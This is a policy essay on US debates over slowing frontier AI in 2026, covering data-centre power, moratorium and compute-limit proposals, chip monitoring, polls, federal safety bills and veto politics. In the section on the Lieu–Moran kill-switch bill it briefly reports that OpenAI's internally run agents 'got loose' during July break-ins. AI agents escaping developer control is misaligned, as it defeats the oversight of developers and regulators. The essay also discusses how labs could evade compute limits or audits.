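The companies that want slower AI development have also asked the government for more electricity and faster permits. Anthropic estimated in its July 2025 report *Build AI in America* that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, and that training a single frontier model might by then take five gigawatts. The company asked the government to open federal land to data centres, shorten environmental reviews and speed up connections to the grid. Trump's Action Plan and permit order, published two days later,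 addressed many of the same issues.

In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to go further and aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. It also asked for faster permits and for the 35% tax credit for chip factories to also cover AI data centres, servers and grid equipment.

Both requests came about a year before Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, so on their own they don't prove that the companies see no conflict. The companies' later actions are better evidence. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic published its case for a speed limit while its computing contracts were in place.

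Support for more data centres can be consistent with support for a slowdown, because a country with far more chips than its rival can hold some of them back from the race and still return to it quickly if the rival cheats. In a paper on competition with China in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it. A critic could still call Anthropic's position hypocritical, because it wanted the estimated five gigawatts of power partly to train larger models.

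More capacity could also go to safety. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research computing for safety, as Anthropic did in that week of July, then doubles its research computing and uses all the added capacity for safety. The share rises to 53% without any cut to other research. Neither federal law nor the accord would require this, and a lab that used the new chips for capabilities would pull ahead of one that used them for safety.

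### A halt to construction

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) presents it as a way to slow AI development and give democracy time to catch up. The House version followed on 24 June and covers both new data centres and expansions of existing ones, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

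*Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the bill applies to AI sites above 20 megawatts. The halt would last until Congress passed a law on AI safety and prosperity that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That law would have to protect jobs, household bills and the environment, and give communities a say over projects. The halt is partly meant to pressure the industry, which would have a strong reason to want a safety law if it could not build without one.

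A moratorium would be simple to check, since nobody can hide the construction of a one-gigawatt campus. It would eventually slow the growth of training runs, and it would slow the supply of AI to everyone else at the same time. It would miss a good deal:

- Better methods would keep raising effective computation, at about two fifths of the old speed by the rough estimate above.
- Frontier labs could buy a larger share of the chips that already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there was room for them to quadruple their use by outbidding others.
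- Owners could put newer chips into old buildings, unless regulators counted that as an upgrade or expansion.
- Companies could build abroad. The bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026), but countries that did have them could still host new sites.

The shortage would probably affect the most dangerous research last, because frontier labs can pay more for chips than a hospital or a university can. A moratorium is therefore a poorly targeted way to slow frontier AI, and it would take a long time to work. It makes more sense for people whose main concern is electricity bills, land or water.

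### Limits on computation

A legal limit on the size of training runs would directly affect frontier models by stopping or delaying the largest final runs. But those runs are a small part of research computing, so a lab could keep nearly all of its experiments and AI researchers going. Better tools and training methods would also make the limit less effective over time, as they would any fixed threshold.

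A strict enough limit would avoid some of these problems, but it would be very burdensome. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants superintelligence stopped, proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, around a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Governments would also have to supervise any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, including machines that many universities and ordinary companies own. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so smaller clusters pose little risk of a secret run. The agreement would restrict some research on better methods too, because otherwise developers would soon be able to train dangerous models within the limit. Lifland links to the proposal as one example of the kind of deal his group would like to negotiate.

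Other researchers would limit how chips are used instead of how many there are. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs shift computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety. Each company would log every job on its chips, label each one as capabilities work or not, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. In the paper's hypothetical example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes up more than half.

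This proposal fits best with fast construction, because data centres stay in use and keep earning money. By Greenblatt's formula, a cut from 66% to 20% would slow software progress by about 42% if research labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be greater in practice, because some of the lost computing power had been running AIs that do research.

But a limit only on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would stop slowing that research if companies kept building. If the company's total computing power grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the original after about ten months. Regulators would have to limit the absolute amount of capabilities research or keep cutting the share. Support for building data centres does conflict with slowing AI development in this case, because faster building would make a fixed percentage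 limit ineffective sooner.

The scheme also depends on companies classifying their research honestly. An experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. They concede that their basic version could not stop a company determined to cheat, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how computing power is divided between uses, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check its figures, but neither step limits the amount of computing power used.

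### Watching the chips

Most of the limits above would be hard to enforce without chip monitoring, though monitoring alone would not slow AI development. The simplest kind checks where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. That could expose smuggling, but it would not show whether a chip in a legal data centre was being used for forbidden research.

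Checking how AI chips are used requires logs, inspectors and a second source of evidence. Large data centres help because comparing a company's logs with electricity use is much easier at a few dozen big sites than at thousands of small ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cloud provider's invoices give inspectors a record that the lab did not write, although a provider that also invests in the lab is not a fully independent source.

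Monitoring would miss undeclared chips and reveal little about ideas that researchers develop with small experiments. It would be easier to build into a new campus than to add to an old one, and the federal government could require it as a condition of leasing land. Biden's order on federal sites set a precedent by requiring developers to supply clean power. The planned campus near Portsmouth, Ohio, would have up to ten gigawatts, more than five times what OpenAI used in all its data centres at the end of 2025. A lease that required the tenants there to keep logs and admit inspectors would not delay construction, and it would give a later Congress the information it needed to set a limit.

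## What do Congress and the public want?

A lasting limit on frontier training would need an act of Congress, and by the end of November 2026 Congress had passed none of the frontier safety bills before it. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few rank it among their most important issues, and much of their worry is about electricity bills, jobs and children.

### "Too fast"

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States from 24 to 28 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Of those interviewed, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

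People felt much the same before the September dispute. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 19% thought the pace was about right, and 16% weren't sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so some people who called the pace "about right" in September may have had no firm opinion.

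The partisan gap in concern about the pace of AI may have widened. Between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points rather than 5. Trump's attacks on the warnings could explain the difference, but the polls used different samples and wording, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

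"Too fast" also covers different complaints. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools and an engineer who fears that an AI will escape human control would both choose it. AP-NORC therefore asked how important several goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many gave that rating to protecting workers. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. The pollsters didn't make anyone choose between the goals, though, and a person can want both human control and a lead over China.

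Many people don't trust politicians to deliver any of this. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In a poll of registered voters, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

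### How many people fear extinction?

Poll results on extinction risk depend heavily on the question asked. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

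These results are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably be concerned that AI might threaten survival and still not think extinction likely. YouGov's question didn't mention AI. Advocates who cite the 73% as public support for a pause are reading too much into it, because people can be concerned about a danger without supporting a particular remedy.

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, and only about 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI. A member of Congress who ignored the danger would have lost few votes over it in June, though the poll came before the July break-ins and Amodei's essay.

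*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys that asked different questions and found more negative than positive views in each.

### Bills, jobs and children

Worries about jobs, children and electricity are at least as common. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fewer worry about their own work. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, including half of the Democrats and about a third of the Republicans. YouGov found that 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development. In a Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses, according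 to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

Slower frontier development would do little for most of these people. A household whose electricity bill has risen needs regulators to make data centres pay their own costs, as Ohio's regulators have tried to do. Waiting 60 days for the next model wouldn't lower the bill. A parent may want age limits on chatbots that already exist. A worker has more to gain from a slowdown, because it would postpone models that could do the job, but companies are still learning to use the models they have. Retraining and unemployment insurance would help workers displaced by either new or existing models. Only people who fear a catastrophe are asking for what Amodei proposes, and even they might prefer strict testing to a limit on the pace of development.

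Politicians can therefore respond to public unease about AI without restricting frontier models. This suits the administration, which is willing to ask companies to pay for power but not to slow AI development.

### Opposition to data centres

A Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) were leading reasons. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Excluding neutral respondents, 70% were opposed, so the two polls differ less than they seem to.

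Politico's poll gave a more favourable result, with 37% in favour of a new data centre nearby and 28% against. But support dropped to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% at $50. This sensitivity to even small increases helps explain why the White House put so much effort into its ratepayer pledge.

Local opponents have power because most data centres need zoning approval from a city or county. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Its researchers collect cases from news reports, public records and social media, and add up the announced investment. This produces large totals because developers often announce more than they build, and a short delay counts as much as a cancellation.

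Heatmap Pro, the research service of the news site Heatmap, used a stricter test, counting only cancellations that followed local opposition. It found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Those projects would have drawn about 4.7 gigawatts, roughly two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even this count doesn't establish that opposition was decisive in every case, because a developer that lacks a tenant or a grid connection may prefer to blame residents.

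A developer that loses in one place can also try elsewhere. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer pursued it outside the city limits instead. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, who wanted an exemption for one project, vetoed it.

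Local disputes over data centres have begun to enter the debate over AI models. On 24 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked his demand for safety testing to data centres in Virginia neighbourhoods, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). An alliance between opponents of data centres and advocates of safety testing makes political sense, since voters who resent a data centre may also listen to doubts about the AI it runs. But their aims differ, because Warner's tests would not stop data centres from being built even if they became law.

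### What the federal bills would do

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table covers the main ones on frontier safety. It draws on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). For the bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, it uses LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

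| Sponsors | What the bill would require | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), Senate | Companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Text still unreleased in mid-September; talks at a standstill by 29 September |
| Warner (D), Senate | Companies test new models for safety before release | One senator blocked it on 29 September |
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | The Energy Department tests the most powerful models, including for loss of control; fines of at least $1 million a day | In the Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
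| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), House | Large developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits and report incidents | Released in July 2026 |
| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), House | Powerful models have a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Not enough support for a floor vote by mid-September |
| Sanders (independent), Senate, and Casar (D), House | A ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a new federal agency | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 |

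Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The Lieu–Moran bill deserves more attention than it has received. Under a reporting law, officials would have learned of the July break-ins, perhaps sooner, but an agency with the power to order a shutdown could have acted on the report. That power would have to cover models that a company runs only internally, because OpenAI's agents were running internally when they got loose. It also wouldn't work once somebody had copied a model's weights to computers that the developer doesn't control.

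A bill's penalties matter as much as the duties it imposes. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August was $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, so Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum fine would take roughly 0.6% of a day's revenue. An earlier Warner bill, from July, would make developers give the National Security Agency a model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). At the minimum rate, a company that ignored the full 21 days would owe $2.1 million, far less than a popular model earns in a day. A court might set higher fines, but a sponsor who wants large companies to obey should tie fines to revenue.

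### One senator's objection

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, joined the request, according to Targeted News Service. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Warner's office told a local news site that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

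The objection is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the bill. Senators often request unanimous consent knowing they'll fail, to make an opponent block a popular measure in public. Cruz objected again the next day, blocking a bill by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

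The Thune–Klobuchar plan had better prospects, since Thune, as majority leader, decided which bills reached the floor. It built on a bill the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. On 11 September it was still the most likely route to a law in 2026, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), but senators disagreed over how far it should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed less than three weeks later that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could take up a bill only after the election.

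Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with anything weaker. Those terms were hard for Cruz to accept. Republican leaders wanted industry to have a large role in any standard. In 2024, a bill that only asked companies to report their own tests could probably have won support from both parties. By September 2026, many Democrats thought such a bill was too weak, and Trump opposed any guardrails.

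### Divisions inside both parties

Johnson gave the Republican leadership's position on 15 September, when he again rejected a moratorium and said of the companies, "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Two weeks later, after the lunch with AI executives, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

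Other Republicans disagree with him and with each other. Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a slowdown. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, appeared with Sanders at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim of a hoax, but wanted the industry to set its own rules first and Congress to then make some of them law.

Hawley has gone furthest among Republican senators. Basu reports that he is investigating AI's "existential risk", an inquiry that can gather evidence and embarrass companies but cannot require a test. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their testing bill, which he described as putting "a little more process" around testing that the administration already does informally. That description understates the change,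 because CAISI tests models with the developer's permission, while the bill would punish a developer who refused.

Democrats agree that the matter is urgent but disagree about what to do. Sanders, who votes with them, and Casar want a ban. Trahan wants disclosure and audits, and calls her bill "just the start", but its limits on state laws have put off some of her colleagues and several safety advocates. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal review. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan select committee that could issue subpoenas. According to Basu, Barack Obama has privately urged the party to make AI a top priority.

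The administration has been largely hostile to executives who asked for rules. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and told the companies that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. Sacks and Ferguson accused them of wanting a cartel or a special exemption. Some of this hostility is tactical, since an official who opposes a law has reason to discredit the people requesting it. But Democrats such as Cantwell don't want the industry to set its own terms either, so the companies' support for a bill may lose it votes in both parties.

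### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026. A month earlier, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that the industry was preparing for that outcome.

AI companies and their investors had spent heavily on the campaign. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent tens of millions of dollars to elect sympathetic candidates and lobby for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Much of the money went through Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. On the other side, OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safety rules.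 Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, run the group.

The news site Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. That makes the groups' records weaker evidence of what voters want, because a group that backed mostly Democrats in a Democratic landslide would have done well whatever it said about AI.

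The campaign made AI a more prominent issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), reports that candidates in both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Polls had found that these worries were widespread. New members can fairly claim a mandate to act on them, but their mandate to slow frontier development is much weaker.

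### What Congress can do against a veto

Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Democrats held 240 House seats and 53 Senate seats, they would need 50 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need Republican support to get those bills to Trump.

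Basu, writing in September, thought consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whoever won Congress. Transformer, writing after the election, considers strong legislation much more likely now, though it would still need Trump's signature. Transformer is right about the agenda, because Democratic leaders can bring a testing bill to a vote once the new Congress meets in January, which would force Republicans to take a position. Basu's caution about the final outcome still seems sound, because Trump has shown no sign of accepting a mandatory limit.

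Congress could make a veto more difficult by attaching safety rules to a bill that Trump needs. He vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Spending bills offer similar leverage. Congress could give CAISI a proper budget, or refuse money for the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. A testing requirement is more likely to survive these negotiations than a limit on the pace of AI development, since Republicans have already sponsored several testing requirements.

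Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's approval. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, and the Senate could create Gallego's select committee by its own resolution. A committee could order a company to hand over safety test results, internal warnings and records of its largest training runs. The government would then regain, case by case, some of the information it lost when Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty. Companies could dispute a subpoena in court for months, and they would want guarantees that their technical secrets wouldn't leak.

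Blumenthal and Hawley could continue their work together under a Democratic chair, but the chair would control the subpoenas. If a committee learned that a company was about to train a model its own staff considered unsafe, it could summon the chief executive and publish what it knew, but it could not order the company to stop.
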